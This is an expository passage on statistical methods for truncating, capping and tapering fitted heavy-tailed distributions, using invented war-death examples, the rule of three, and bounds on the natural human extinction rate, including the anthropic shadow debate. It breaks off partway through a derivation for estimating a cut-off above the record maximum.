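# Truncating Fitted Tail Distributions for Catastrophes Without Precedent

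## What it means to cut off a fitted tail

Truncating a probability distribution means removing the probability it assigns to outcomes beyond some size and rescaling the rest to sum to one. Risk analysts truncate distributions fitted to records of floods, earthquakes, insurance claims, wars and pandemics. These distributions usually assign some probability to events larger than any that have happened, and may assign some to impossible events, such as a war that kills more people than are alive. Analysts can exclude the impossible events by truncating the distribution at a chosen size.

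The largest outcomes make up the *tail* of a distribution. Analysts describe a tail by its *exceedance probability*, the probability that an event is larger than a stated size. If 3 of 100 recorded floods rose above four metres, the observed exceedance probability at four metres is 3%. If no recorded flood reached six metres, the same method gives zero at six metres. Few levee builders would rely on that zero, so analysts fit a smooth curve to the recorded floods and extend it past the largest one, the *record maximum*. A catastrophe larger than any before it lies on the extended part of the curve, so its estimated probability depends on the curve's shape and on where, if anywhere, the analyst ends it.

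### The Pareto tail

For many kinds of disaster the usual first choice of curve is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. Its exceedance probability falls as size to the power of minus alpha:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^alpha, for any x at or above m

Here X is the size of an event, m is the smallest size the analyst counts, and alpha is the *tail exponent*. A low alpha means a heavy tail. For events 100 times larger, the exceedance probability falls to a tenth if alpha is 0.5 and to a thousandth if alpha is 1.5.

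Estimates of alpha for real disasters fall on both sides of 1, and a Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when alpha is 1 or below. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects published values of between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses, around 0.7 for some windstorm losses, around 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear power accidents. If the possible sizes are divided into bands, each starting at ten times the size of the one before, then with alpha at 0.5 each band is about a third as likely as the band below it. The events in it are ten times larger, so it adds about three times as much to the mean, and the sum grows without limit. With alpha at 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much as the band below, and the sum is finite.

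Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on the grounds that they often fit the data better than the alternatives, even though an infinite mean looks absurd for deaths or dollars, which are both limited. They add that a finite average in the record is no evidence against an infinite mean, because every finite sample has a finite average. Under such a model, the sample average does not settle as more events are recorded. The case for these models still rests on fit, and *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) includes the caveat that nobody can say for sure that a real data set came from one.

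### Why analysts fit a generalised Pareto distribution

A good fit to past events is a weak reason to trust a curve beyond them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations, supplies a better one. Take observations from almost any distribution, keep only those above a high threshold u, and write down by how much each exceeds it. In the 1970s Balkema and de Haan, and separately Pickands, proved that as the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a member of a single family, the *generalised Pareto distribution* (GPD). Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the approximation that follows:

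P(Y − u > x, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + xi × x / sigma)^(−1/xi)

Y is the observation, sigma sets the scale, and xi, the *shape parameter*, determines how the tail behaves. When xi is positive, the tail is Pareto-like, with alpha equal to 1/xi. When xi is zero, the tail is exponential and falls much faster. When xi is negative, the distribution has a finite end, at a distance of sigma divided by the absolute value of xi above the threshold. A forecaster can use this one family without knowing which distribution produced the smaller events. She picks a threshold, estimates sigma and xi from the events above it, and extends the curve to larger events.

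The theorem concerns a limit, though, and a record of disasters is finite. If the analyst sets the threshold too high, she has few events left to estimate from (Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20). If she sets it too low, she fits the tail partly to events that do not belong to it. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the estimate of xi. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025), a study of climate simulations, deals with this by fixing xi at zero in advance, which makes the results more stable but assumes an exponential tail.

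A fitted end-point can mislead too. The normal distribution has no upper limit, and in theory its excesses approach the exponential case, but very slowly. Belzile and Davison report that a GPD fitted to normal data typically has a negative xi. An analyst who took that result literally would report a maximum possible value for a quantity that has none. Finally, the standard use of the method assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the process that produced past events will also produce future ones, and no choice of threshold can correct for this assumption being wrong.

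### Truncation and the operations that resemble it

When xi is positive, the fitted curve has no end. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, describe the practical trouble this causes: the model leaves some probability on losses that are "unreasonably large or even impossible". Truncation deals with it bluntly. The analyst picks a *cut-off* T, deletes all the probability above T, and divides what remains by the share that survived. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m the result is:

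P(X > x) = [(m/x)^alpha − (m/T)^alpha] / [1 − (m/T)^alpha], for x between m and T

Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, take this formula from earlier work by Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska. The subtraction in the numerator brings the curve down to exactly zero at T, and the denominator does the rescaling. With nothing above T, the mean exists for every positive alpha, as *On the Truncated Pareto Distribution with applications* (2008) notes. For any alpha other than 1 it works out as:

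mean = m × alpha/(alpha − 1) × [1 − (m/T)^(alpha − 1)] / [1 − (m/T)^alpha]

So far the analyst has fitted first and cut afterwards, which leaves alpha alone. She could instead fit the truncated formula directly to the data, and then alpha may change a good deal. Beirlant and colleagues use a list of 124 earthquakes between 1900 and 2011 that each killed at least 1,000 people. From the largest 21, the estimate of alpha is 0.90 without a cut-off and 0.43 with one. The very largest earthquakes were less deadly than the straight Pareto pattern would suggest. A model without a cut-off can accommodate that only through a steeper tail, whereas a model with one can put the shortfall down to the cut-off and keep the tail below it heavy. (Statistical tests exist for whether a data set calls for a cut-off at all.)

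*Capping*, which is easily confused with truncation, moves the probability above a limit onto the limit itself, whereas truncation deletes it. Insurance contracts often cap payments. In the excess-of-loss contracts that Albrecher and Beirlant describe, a reinsurer pays the part of each claim above an agreed amount, up to a maximum, so a claim far beyond the maximum still costs the reinsurer the full maximum. Capping a distribution of war deaths at world population treats every impossibly large war as one that kills everybody, which leaves a lump of probability on that outcome that truncation would not. Usage varies, however, and *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky, 2010) uses "truncated" for a model that moves outcomes above the limit to the limit, or slightly past it.

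Another option is *tapering*, which makes the tail fall faster beyond some size without cutting it off abruptly. Insurers call this tempering, as do Albrecher and Beirlant. They expect it in insurance partly because companies may inspect the largest claims more closely, which would thin out the top of the distribution without setting a maximum.

A data point is *censored* when the analyst knows only that it exceeds a limit, as when a historian can establish that a war killed at least a million people but not how many more. Poudyal and Brazauskas (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data*, distinguish this from truncated data, in which the analyst does not even know how many events fell outside the observed range. A deductible truncates an insurer's data from below, since policyholders do not report small losses, while a policy limit censors the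 data from above, since the insurer knows that a loss passed the limit but may not know by how much. Censoring resembles capping, because every event above the limit is recorded at the limit. But censored events were larger than recorded, so an analyst who treats the recorded values as exact will make the tail too light.

Some analysts trim the data, dropping the largest observations before fitting a distribution, or winsorize it, replacing those observations with the nearest value they keep. Poudyal and Brazauskas use both methods to stop a few odd claims from dominating an estimate, and they adjust their formulas for the missing or altered data. Neither method gives the fitted distribution an upper limit. A Pareto curve fitted to trimmed data still extends to infinity, though its alpha may differ. Anyone who drops the worst disasters without the adjustment loses the events most relevant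 to the question and will tend to get a tail that is too light.

### A worked example with invented wars

In an invented example, every war kills at least 1,000 people, and deaths follow a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 0.5. One analyst truncates the distribution at 80 million deaths because no war on record has killed more. Another truncates it at 8 billion, the world population, because no war could kill more people than that.

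Before truncation, the probability that a war kills more than 80 million people is the square root of 1,000/80,000,000, or about 0.35%, which is one war in 283. For 8 billion people, it is about 0.035%, or one war in 2,828. The analysts' disagreement therefore concerns the roughly 0.32% of probability between the two cut-offs. Their curves hardly differ elsewhere, and the median war kills about 3,970 people with the lower cut-off and about 4,000 with the higher one.

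Their means are another matter. When alpha is exactly 0.5, the formula for the truncated mean simplifies to the square root of m × T:

- with the cut-off at the record, √(1,000 × 80,000,000) ≈ 283,000 deaths per war
- with the cut-off at world population, √(1,000 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 2.83 million deaths per war

Lowering the cut-off from 8 billion deaths to 80 million removes only 0.32% of the probability but 90% of the mean. Nearly all the expected deaths in the second analyst's model come from wars larger than any in the record.

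A third analyst also takes the world population of 8 billion as the limit but caps the distribution there, moving the 0.035% of probability above 8 billion deaths to exactly 8 billion. This adds 0.00035355 × 8 billion, or about 2.83 million deaths per war, to the mean, and smaller wars add about the same amount. Her mean is about 5.66 million, twice that of her colleague who truncated at the same limit. The difference comes entirely from how each treats the one war in 2,828 that the fitted distribution puts above the limit.

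With alpha at 1.5 and everything else unchanged, the choice of cut-off barely affects the mean. It is about 2,989 deaths with the lower cut-off, about 2,999 with the higher one, and exactly 3,000 with none. The table gives these means and those for two values of alpha in between.

| Alpha | Truncated at 80 million | Truncated at 8 billion | Capped at 8 billion | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 283,000 | 2,830,000 | 5,660,000 | infinite |
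| 1.0 | 11,290 | 15,895 | 16,895 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 7,443 | 8,756 | 8,960 | 11,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,989 | 2,999 | 2,999 | 3,000 |

The cut-off governs the mean only when the tail is heavy enough. When alpha is below 1, the mean rises roughly in proportion to T^(1 − alpha), so a cut-off 100 times higher multiplies it by ten when alpha is 0.5. When alpha is exactly 1, the mean rises with the logarithm of T. Above 1 it levels off, but slowly if alpha is close to 1. At 1.1 the mean is finite without any cut-off, yet lowering the cut-off still reduces it by 15%. Even an analyst with a real record may not know which row of the table applies. For one set of marine liability claims, Albrecher and Beirlant report estimates of xi between 0.8 and 1.1, which correspond to an alpha between about 0.9 and 1.25, and they call the existence of a mean questionable.

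This illustrates a warning from Chen and Wang, who accept that imposing a bound always avoids an infinite mean but say that the results may then vary or even mislead. With alpha at 0.5, the figure of 283,000 deaths is the geometric mean of the smallest war the analyst counts and the largest she allows, so it deserves about as much confidence as her reason for setting the upper limit at 80 million.

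A tail with a finite mean can still behave like a heavy one in practice. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky show that the behaviour of the total of many events depends on how many of them are expected to reach the cut-off. If that number tends to zero as the sample grows, they call the truncation soft, and the total behaves as it would without the cut-off. If the number grows without limit, the truncation is hard, and the total behaves like a sum of light-tailed quantities. A hundred of the invented wars would contain, on average, 0.035 wars above 8 billion. This is loosely a case of soft truncation, so the average of those hundred wars could be very far from 2.83 million.

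### Impossible outcomes and unseen ones

"Unreasonably large or even impossible" combines two reasons for a cut-off, and each of the invented analysts relies on one of them. The analyst who chose 8 billion holds that a larger outcome is impossible. Many real limits are of this kind. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky mention a computer file system that cannot store a file above 4 gigabytes, and Albrecher and Beirlant mention the total value of the buildings in an area, which limits what a natural catastrophe there can cost an insurer of buildings. In the earth sciences, according to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), the size of the system usually limits the largest events. These limits come from known facts about the contract, the machine or the terrain, which would hold whatever the record contained. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and colleagues (2014), in *Extreme value statistics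 for truncated Pareto-type distributions*, point out that a cut-off can be so high that it has no visible effect on the data, and then the analyst has to learn of it from another source.

The analyst who chose 80 million has no such fact. She chose it because no war has killed more people. Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky note that some researchers treat the finite size of a sample as the source of truncation. Such a cut-off moves whenever a new event breaks the record, and it would have been lower before the worst war on record. It also contradicts the curve she fitted. The cut-off gives zero probability to wars that kill more than 80 million people, but under the curve one war in 283 is that deadly, so the next 283 wars have about a 63% chance of including at least one.

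## What a historical record can bound

The analyst who cut off her distribution at 80 million deaths treated the worst war on record as an upper limit. Other cut-offs rely on logic, physics or contracts, and each justifies something different.

A logical limit holds by definition. No war can kill more people than there are, so an analyst can give zero probability to one that does. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero always stays zero. Assigning zero is therefore justified only if no evidence could ever count against the limit. But a logical limit is usually far above any recorded event, and it gives no reason to think that outcomes just below it are unlikely. An analyst who cuts off war deaths at 8 billion still has to decide how probable a war with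 7 billion deaths is.

Physical limits come from facts about size or energy. A fault's length limits the size of the earthquakes it can produce, and engineers have estimated similar limits for rainfall. These limits can be wrong if the theory or measurements behind them are wrong. If a geologist has underestimated a fault's length, or overlooked that it could rupture together with its neighbour, an earthquake could exceed her limit. She should therefore leave some probability above the limit, in proportion to her doubts about it.

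If a policy has a limit of $10 million, the insurer will pay no more than that, even if a fire does $50 million of damage. Albrecher and Beirlant list policy limits among the reasons to truncate a distribution of claims, but capping describes the payments better when the insurer pays the full limit on every larger loss.

The largest event on record gives only a lower bound on the largest possible event. If one war has killed 80 million people, the largest possible war is at least that deadly, but this sets no upper limit on its size. The historical record does bound how often larger events happen, and two short derivations show how tightly.

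### The chance of a new record

Suppose a historical record holds n events, and an analyst wants the probability that at least one of the next N will be larger than all of them. She needs to assume that the events are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally probable. *Extremes and Records* (2019) describes the simplest case, in which n events are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so the latest event is the largest with probability 1/n.

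The same argument covers the future. Put the n past events and the N future ones in a single list. The largest of the n + N is equally likely to be any of them, and N of them are still to come. Ignoring ties, this gives:

P(a new record in the next N events) = N / (n + N)

After 100 wars, there is a 9% chance that at least one of the next 10 will be larger than any so far, and a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 will be. Truncating the distribution at the largest war so far sets both probabilities to zero.

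This formula does not depend on the distribution of sizes, so it holds for heavy tails, light tails and distributions with a finite end. In the invented example, the analyst treated her fitted curve as known and calculated a 63% chance that the next 283 wars would include one above 80 million deaths. Without a fitted curve, a record of 283 wars gives a 50% chance that the next 283 will include a new maximum.

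For the same reason, the formula does not show how large the new record will be, which depends on the underlying distribution. If F(x) is the probability that a single event is no larger than x, then the probability that the nth event is no larger than x, given that it is a record, is F(x)ⁿ (*Some Results on Joint Record Events*, 2017). With a Pareto tail and an alpha of 0.5, an event that breaks the old record has a 32% chance of being more than ten times as large. With an alpha of 1.5, the chance is 3%. If the distribution ends just above the old record, the chance is zero. The probability of a new record is the same in all three cases.

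### The rule of three

Often the analyst has a definite event in mind, such as a war with more than 80 million deaths, and the record contains none. Let p be the probability of such an event in any one year, and suppose that the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, she looks for the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

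(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 200 years without such an event, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is 3/200, or 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next century would be about 78%.

The rule is a standard tool in medicine, where n is the number of patients. If none of 1,500 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its probability is 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. It also reports that the rule appears in the medical literature from 1975, but that its origin could not be traced. In the approximation used here, changing the confidence level changes only the numerator, so the bound is 2.3/n at 90% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. *Statistical design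 considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows for different confidence levels.

The 1.5% bound means that if p were any higher, a record this quiet would occur less than 5% of the time. This is different from saying that p has a 95% chance of being below 1.5%, which would also depend on what the analyst believed before she saw the record. The bound is also not a best estimate. If she records each year's largest flood for 200 years, the new-record formula puts the chance that next year's flood will be the largest yet at 1/201, or about 0.5%, which is a third of the upper bound. A short record gives a high bound even when the true risk is tiny. For example, twenty quiet years give a bound of about 15% a year.

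The rule of three also bounds how often catastrophes happen, but not how large they are. Suppose that no war in 200 years has killed more than 80 million people. The annual probability of such a war is then at most about 1.5%, but the record does not determine how to divide that 1.5% among death tolls above 80 million. It adds 1.2 million expected deaths a year if all of it belongs to wars just above the old maximum and 120 million if all of it belongs to wars that kill 8 billion people, and the record gives no reason to prefer the lower figure.

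### Where the conditions fail

The rule of three requires independent years, a constant annual probability and a complete record. Exchangeability is weaker than independence with a constant probability, but a trend in event size or a gap in the record can violate it too.

Independence fails when disasters cluster. In an extreme case, some decades have a disaster every year and the others have none. Two hundred quiet years then amount to only 20 observations, one per decade. The chance that a given decade is a bad one has an upper bound of about 14%, and so does the chance of a disaster in any given year. Independence also fails when a hazard builds up between events, as strain does on a fault. A long quiet period may then be a reason to expect an earthquake soon.

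Stationarity includes a constant annual probability. If the probability has changed, a quiet record limits only its average over the period. Suppose that it was ten times as high in the last 50 of the 200 quiet years as in the first 150. The rule of three limits the sum of the annual probabilities to about 3, so the current probability could be as high as 4.6%, about three times the 1.5% limit under a constant rate.

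Changes in exposure can make events larger without making them more frequent. An epidemic that kills 1% of humanity kills 10 million people when the population is 1 billion and 80 million when it is 8 billion. Population growth therefore makes a future epidemic more likely to set a record for deaths than a past one was, so N/(n + N) is too low. An analyst can partly correct for this by counting deaths as a share of population. Insurers have a similar problem with natural catastrophes, and Albrecher and Beirlant say models of these have to allow for climate change.

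The method is weakest for new causes, because the years before a cause existed carry no information about it. For a weapon invented 50 years ago, n is at most 50, however long the history of war, and the bound is 6% a year. Animal extinctions show that a new cause, in this case people, can push a rate far above a sound estimate from a long record. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* starts from the background rate of the last 2 million years, about 2 extinctions per century for every 10,000 species. For the 29,400 vertebrate species it covers, that rate implies about 9 extinctions between 1900 and 2050, but about 543 vertebrate species are already known to have disappeared since 1900.

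Records can also be incomplete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *Missing data as data* notes that hearing of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence that there were none than hearing of none from 10%. If historians would have noticed only half of the disasters of a given kind, 200 years with none recorded count as 100, and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to 3%.

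Missing events can also push estimates the other way. Chroniclers are more likely to have left out small wars than large ones. If they recorded 100 wars but missed 200 small ones, the chance that the next 100 wars will include one larger than any before is 100/400, or 25%, while the incomplete list gives 50%. The newest part of a record may also have gaps, since insurers learn of some claims only years after the loss.

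### How long humanity has survived

The best-known use of a record in which a catastrophe has never happened to bound its probability concerns human extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) ask how high the annual probability of extinction from natural causes could be, given that humanity is still here. Survival is evidence about all natural causes together, including unknown ones. Adding up the probabilities of individual hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would rely on very uncertain estimates and leave out hazards that nobody has discovered.

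Their model assumes a constant extinction rate mu, so the chance of surviving for t years is e^(−mu × t). This is the continuous-time version of the earlier chance of a quiet record. They compare each rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, under which humanity was almost certain to survive this long. A rate has a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 if it makes that survival a tenth as probable as the very low rate does. The result also depends on when the record starts, so they try four starting points.

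| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate with relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Annual rate with relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 256,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

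Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from the Ethiopian fossils with modest confidence that the natural rate is below 1 in 87,000 a year, and with near certainty that it is below 1 in 14,000. The rule of three, with its 5% threshold, would give 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000. The later rows give tighter bounds but depend more on the assumption that the earlier populations faced the same risks as modern humans.

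Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check these bounds against other evidence. Fossil estimates of mammalian extinction rates run up to 1.8 per million species a year, well below the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. The median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The fossil record of the last 541 million years contains 18 mass extinctions, about one every 30 million years. Published estimates of how often supervolcanoes eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material range from once in 1.1 million years to once in 17,000 years. The higher frequency is well above 1 in 87,000, which would cast doubt on the bound if every such eruption threatened extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that they do. Human communities in South Africa thrived after the largest eruption of the last 2 million years, about 74,000 years ago.

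The bound does not apply to human-made risks, because the method covers only risks that have stayed constant or declined over the whole period. Nuclear weapons have existed for almost none of the 200,000 years. If the record for nuclear extinction starts in 1945, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3.7% a year, which constrains the risk very little. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, adds that further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

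Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that human-made risks are probably higher than natural ones, though they call the evidence speculative. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one in a thousand nuclear wars caused extinction, his lower figure would imply an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the paper's loosest bound. They also mention biotechnology and artificial general intelligence as possible sources of new risks.

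The bound is still somewhat useful when modern conditions make a natural hazard worse. For example, air travel could spread a disease worldwide that would once have threatened only one region. If such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the tightest bound. The bound cannot rule out a risk that high, but it shows how much of it must come from modern conditions.

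### The anthropic shadow

People can find evidence only of past catastrophes that allowed observers to exist afterward, so the worst catastrophes are missing from their records. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this biases estimates of risk. The term "anthropic shadow" refers to the histories that nobody could observe.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. Given that people exist now, the probability that the catastrophe happened in their past is:

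PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this is 1/11. Anyone who took 1/11 as the probability of the catastrophe would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and that factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical records as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. They expect the bias to matter most where estimates rely on evidence left on Earth, as with supervolcanoes. It doesn't distort estimates of the risk of a collision with a black hole, because astronomers can base those on what they know of nearby stars, which doesn't depend on Earth's having escaped past catastrophes.

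Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether survivorship bias undermines the natural extinction bound. They assumed that early humans needed time to become observers, meaning people able to study their own past, and modeled that time in several ways. In the simplest model, observers arise by chance at a constant rate. However low that rate is, the bound weakens by less than a factor of two, from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If extinction rates were very high, the few lineages that produced observers would mostly have done so early, so those observers would see a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence against a high extinction rate. The bound breaks down only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time close to 200,000 years. They find this implausible, partly because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, long before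 they became widespread in Europe.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and the fact that they could not have had different evidence does not matter in itself. Arguments for a shadow often use the example of an angler whose net has six-inch holes. She can catch only long fish, so her catch is no evidence about short ones. Thomas changes the example so that she knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no short fish, even though she still could not have caught one.

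His main case is a sequence of generations on Earth. Before each generation there is a chance p of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance q. Jack lives in generation n and finds traces of k eruptions. The probability of exactly k eruptions, none of them fatal, is:

[n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × q^k

Survival contributes only the last factor, which does not contain p. Jack should therefore compare values of p exactly as he would for a coin that had landed heads k times in n flips, and the best-supported value is k/n. The general version of Ćirković and colleagues' model contains the same expression.

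The factor of 5.5 is correct for predicting the frequency of past eruptions from a known p. If Jack knew that p was 0.5 and q was 0.1, he should expect eruptions in about 1/11 of past generations, because life is more likely to survive histories with few eruptions. But he knows the frequency and wants to estimate p. Suppose he finds 10 eruptions in 110 generations. Given that life survived, that frequency favours a p of 0.5. But survival is also evidence about p. Life has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of lasting 110 generations if p is 1/11, and about 3 chances in 10^29 if p is 0.5. When Jack counts both pieces of evidence, the two effects cancel and his estimate returns to 1/11. Thomas calls the mistake of ignoring the evidence from survival base-rate neglect, the same error a doctor makes by interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

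The algebra is hard to fault, so a defender of the shadow has to deny that Jack may treat eruptions like coin flips. Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who knows the same geological facts but whose existence never depended on eruptions on Earth. The only relevant difference between Jack and Jill is that each knows which of the two they are, and Thomas sees no reason why this should bear on p. He admits that one step is controversial. Someone who did not yet know who she was would be more likely to turn out to be a given individual in a world with few people than in one with many. If she matched her beliefs to the known chances before learning who she was, learning it would shift her towards worlds with fewer people, and so towards fatal eruptions. Thomas holds that she should match them in ordinary situations, when she knows who she is, and need not worry about the stranger situation in which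 she doesn't.

He finds the same error in the adjusted figures for natural extinction. The adjustment takes the existence of observers as given, which discards the evidence that humanity survived long enough to produce them. Including that evidence restores the original bounds, among them 1 in 87,000.

The two approaches also give different bounds for events that would destroy the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, avoid relying on the planet's survival by using its formation date. They reason that if such events were common, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. Their method implies, at 95% confidence, that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas treats the 13.7 billion years since the big bang as an ordinary record with no events, and the rule of three then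 gives at least 4.5 billion years.

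## Estimating a cut-off from the data

The standard statistical estimate of a cut-off is the record maximum, which is only a lower bound on the largest possible event. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006) derive this estimate in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution* and propose a test for whether the data show a cut-off at all. Later methods can place the cut-off above the record. All of these methods rely on the same kind of evidence, a shortage of very large events compared with the number an analyst would expect from the smaller ones.

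### Why the best-fitting cut-off is the record

In maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a distribution, the analyst chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For a Pareto distribution with minimum m and cut-off T, the probability density at an event of size x is:

f(x) = alpha × m^alpha × x^(−alpha − 1) / [1 − (m/T)^alpha], for x between m and T

The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these densities, one for each event. T appears only in the denominator. Lowering T toward the largest observed event raises the density at every event, because less of the probability is spread over sizes that nobody has observed. If T is below the largest event, that event has zero density and the likelihood is zero. The best-fitting cut-off is therefore exactly the size of the largest observed event, whatever the value of alpha. This would be true even if the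 data came from a Pareto distribution with no cut-off.

The estimate is biased low, because the largest event cannot exceed the true cut-off and almost always falls below it. The size of the gap depends on how much probability the cut-off removes. Aban and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 100 observations, with a minimum of 1, a cut-off of 10 and an alpha of 0.8. Their estimators performed well, although an older set designed to be unbiased had slightly less bias. A Pareto distribution with this alpha and no cut-off would put 16% of its observations above 10, so the largest of 100 truncated observations is typically close to the cut-off, at about 9.6.

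The cut-off is much harder to estimate for the invented wars. With alpha at 0.5 and a true limit of 8 billion deaths, only 0.035% of the untruncated distribution lies above the limit. The deadliest of 100 wars then has a median of about 19 million deaths, so a typical estimate of the cut-off would be about 400 times too low. The record would need about 4,700 wars to have an even chance of including one with at least 4 billion deaths, half the limit.

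The cut-off also affects the estimate of alpha. Without a cut-off, analysts commonly use the *Hill estimator*: they divide each large event by the threshold, take the logarithm of each ratio, and average the logarithms to get H. The estimate of alpha is 1/H. A cut-off removes the largest ratios, which makes H too small and alpha too large. Aban and colleagues correct for this by solving:

H = 1/alpha − R^alpha × ln(1/R) / (1 − R^alpha)

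R is the threshold divided by the record maximum. The term after the minus sign is always positive, so the corrected alpha is always lower than Hill's. This is why the earthquake deaths gave a much lower alpha with a cut-off than without one.

### Testing for the absence of a cut-off

Since maximum likelihood returns a cut-off for any data set, the analyst needs a separate test of whether there is one. Aban and colleagues start from the hypothesis that there is none. On that hypothesis, the expected number of events above the record is n × (m/record)^alpha, and the probability of seeing no such event is approximately:

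p = exp[−n × (m/record)^alpha]

A small p means an untruncated tail would probably have produced a larger event by now. In practice, the analyst estimates alpha with the Hill estimator and fits the curve to only the largest events.

One example from Aban and colleagues is the daily change in Amazon's share price, up or down, on 1,378 trading days between 1998 and mid-2003. The largest change was $15.53. From the 100 largest changes, the Hill estimate of alpha is 2.34, and a Pareto tail with that alpha predicts about 4.9 changes above $15.53. There were none, which gives a p-value of about 0.7%. The truncated curve, with an alpha of 1.68, follows the data much better. Aban and colleagues suggest that the stock exchange's automatic brakes on trading may be responsible for the cut-off. Even so, $15.53 is a poor limit on future changes, because a more expensive share can move by more dollars.

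For the invented wars, suppose that the data contain 100 wars and that the deadliest killed 80 million people. With alpha at 0.5, the expected number of wars above 80 million is 100 × 0.0035, or about 0.35, so p, the probability that an untruncated tail would produce no war above 80 million, is about 70%. The absence of a deadlier war is therefore no evidence of a cut-off. To reject the untruncated tail at the 5% level, the expected number has to reach 3 (the same 3 as in the rule of three), which requires about 850 wars with none above 80 million. By then, an untruncated tail would typically have produced a war with about 1.5 billion deaths.

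With 100 wars, the analyst would reject the untruncated tail only if no war had killed more than about 1.1 million people. That happens about 5% of the time whether there is no limit or a true limit of 8 billion, so the test has almost no power to detect the one limit that certainly exists. The analyst would need about 8,500 wars to guarantee a rejection.

These figures treat alpha as known. A Hill estimate of 0.5 from 100 wars has a standard error of about 0.05, and within two standard errors p ranges from about a third (alpha = 0.4) to 89% (alpha = 0.6). A real cut-off also makes the Hill estimate too high, which lowers the expected number of larger events and makes the cut-off harder to detect.

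The choice of how many events to include in the tail also matters. Aban and colleagues analyse the differences between 2,618 measurements of how easily water passes through the ground at an air force base in Mississippi. The p-value is 4% when they fit the tail to about the 50 largest differences, 1.2% with 100, and 0.01% with 300. They advise using as many observations as the curve still fits, but they judge the fit from a plot, which leaves an analyst some room to reach a preferred answer.

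### Placing the cut-off above the record

In their work on truncated Pareto tails, Beirlant and colleagues relax two of these restrictions. They require the data to follow a Pareto curve only above some threshold, and they allow the estimated cut-off to exceed the largest observed value.

Beirlant and colleagues begin by plotting the logarithm of each event's size against the logarithm of the share of events at least that large. Pareto data lie along a straight line. If the distribution has a cut-off, the points for the largest events bend below the line. Beirlant and colleagues then add a constant to each share before taking its logarithm. The constant is the probability that the untruncated distribution puts above the cut-off divided by the probability it puts below. With the right constant, the bent part of the plot becomes straight, so the analyst can check by eye whether a truncated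 Pareto distribution fits.

The estimate of the cut-off follows from the same constant. When the whole data set follows the Pareto curve, their formula comes to approximately:

(m/T)^alpha ≈ (m/record)^alpha − 1/n

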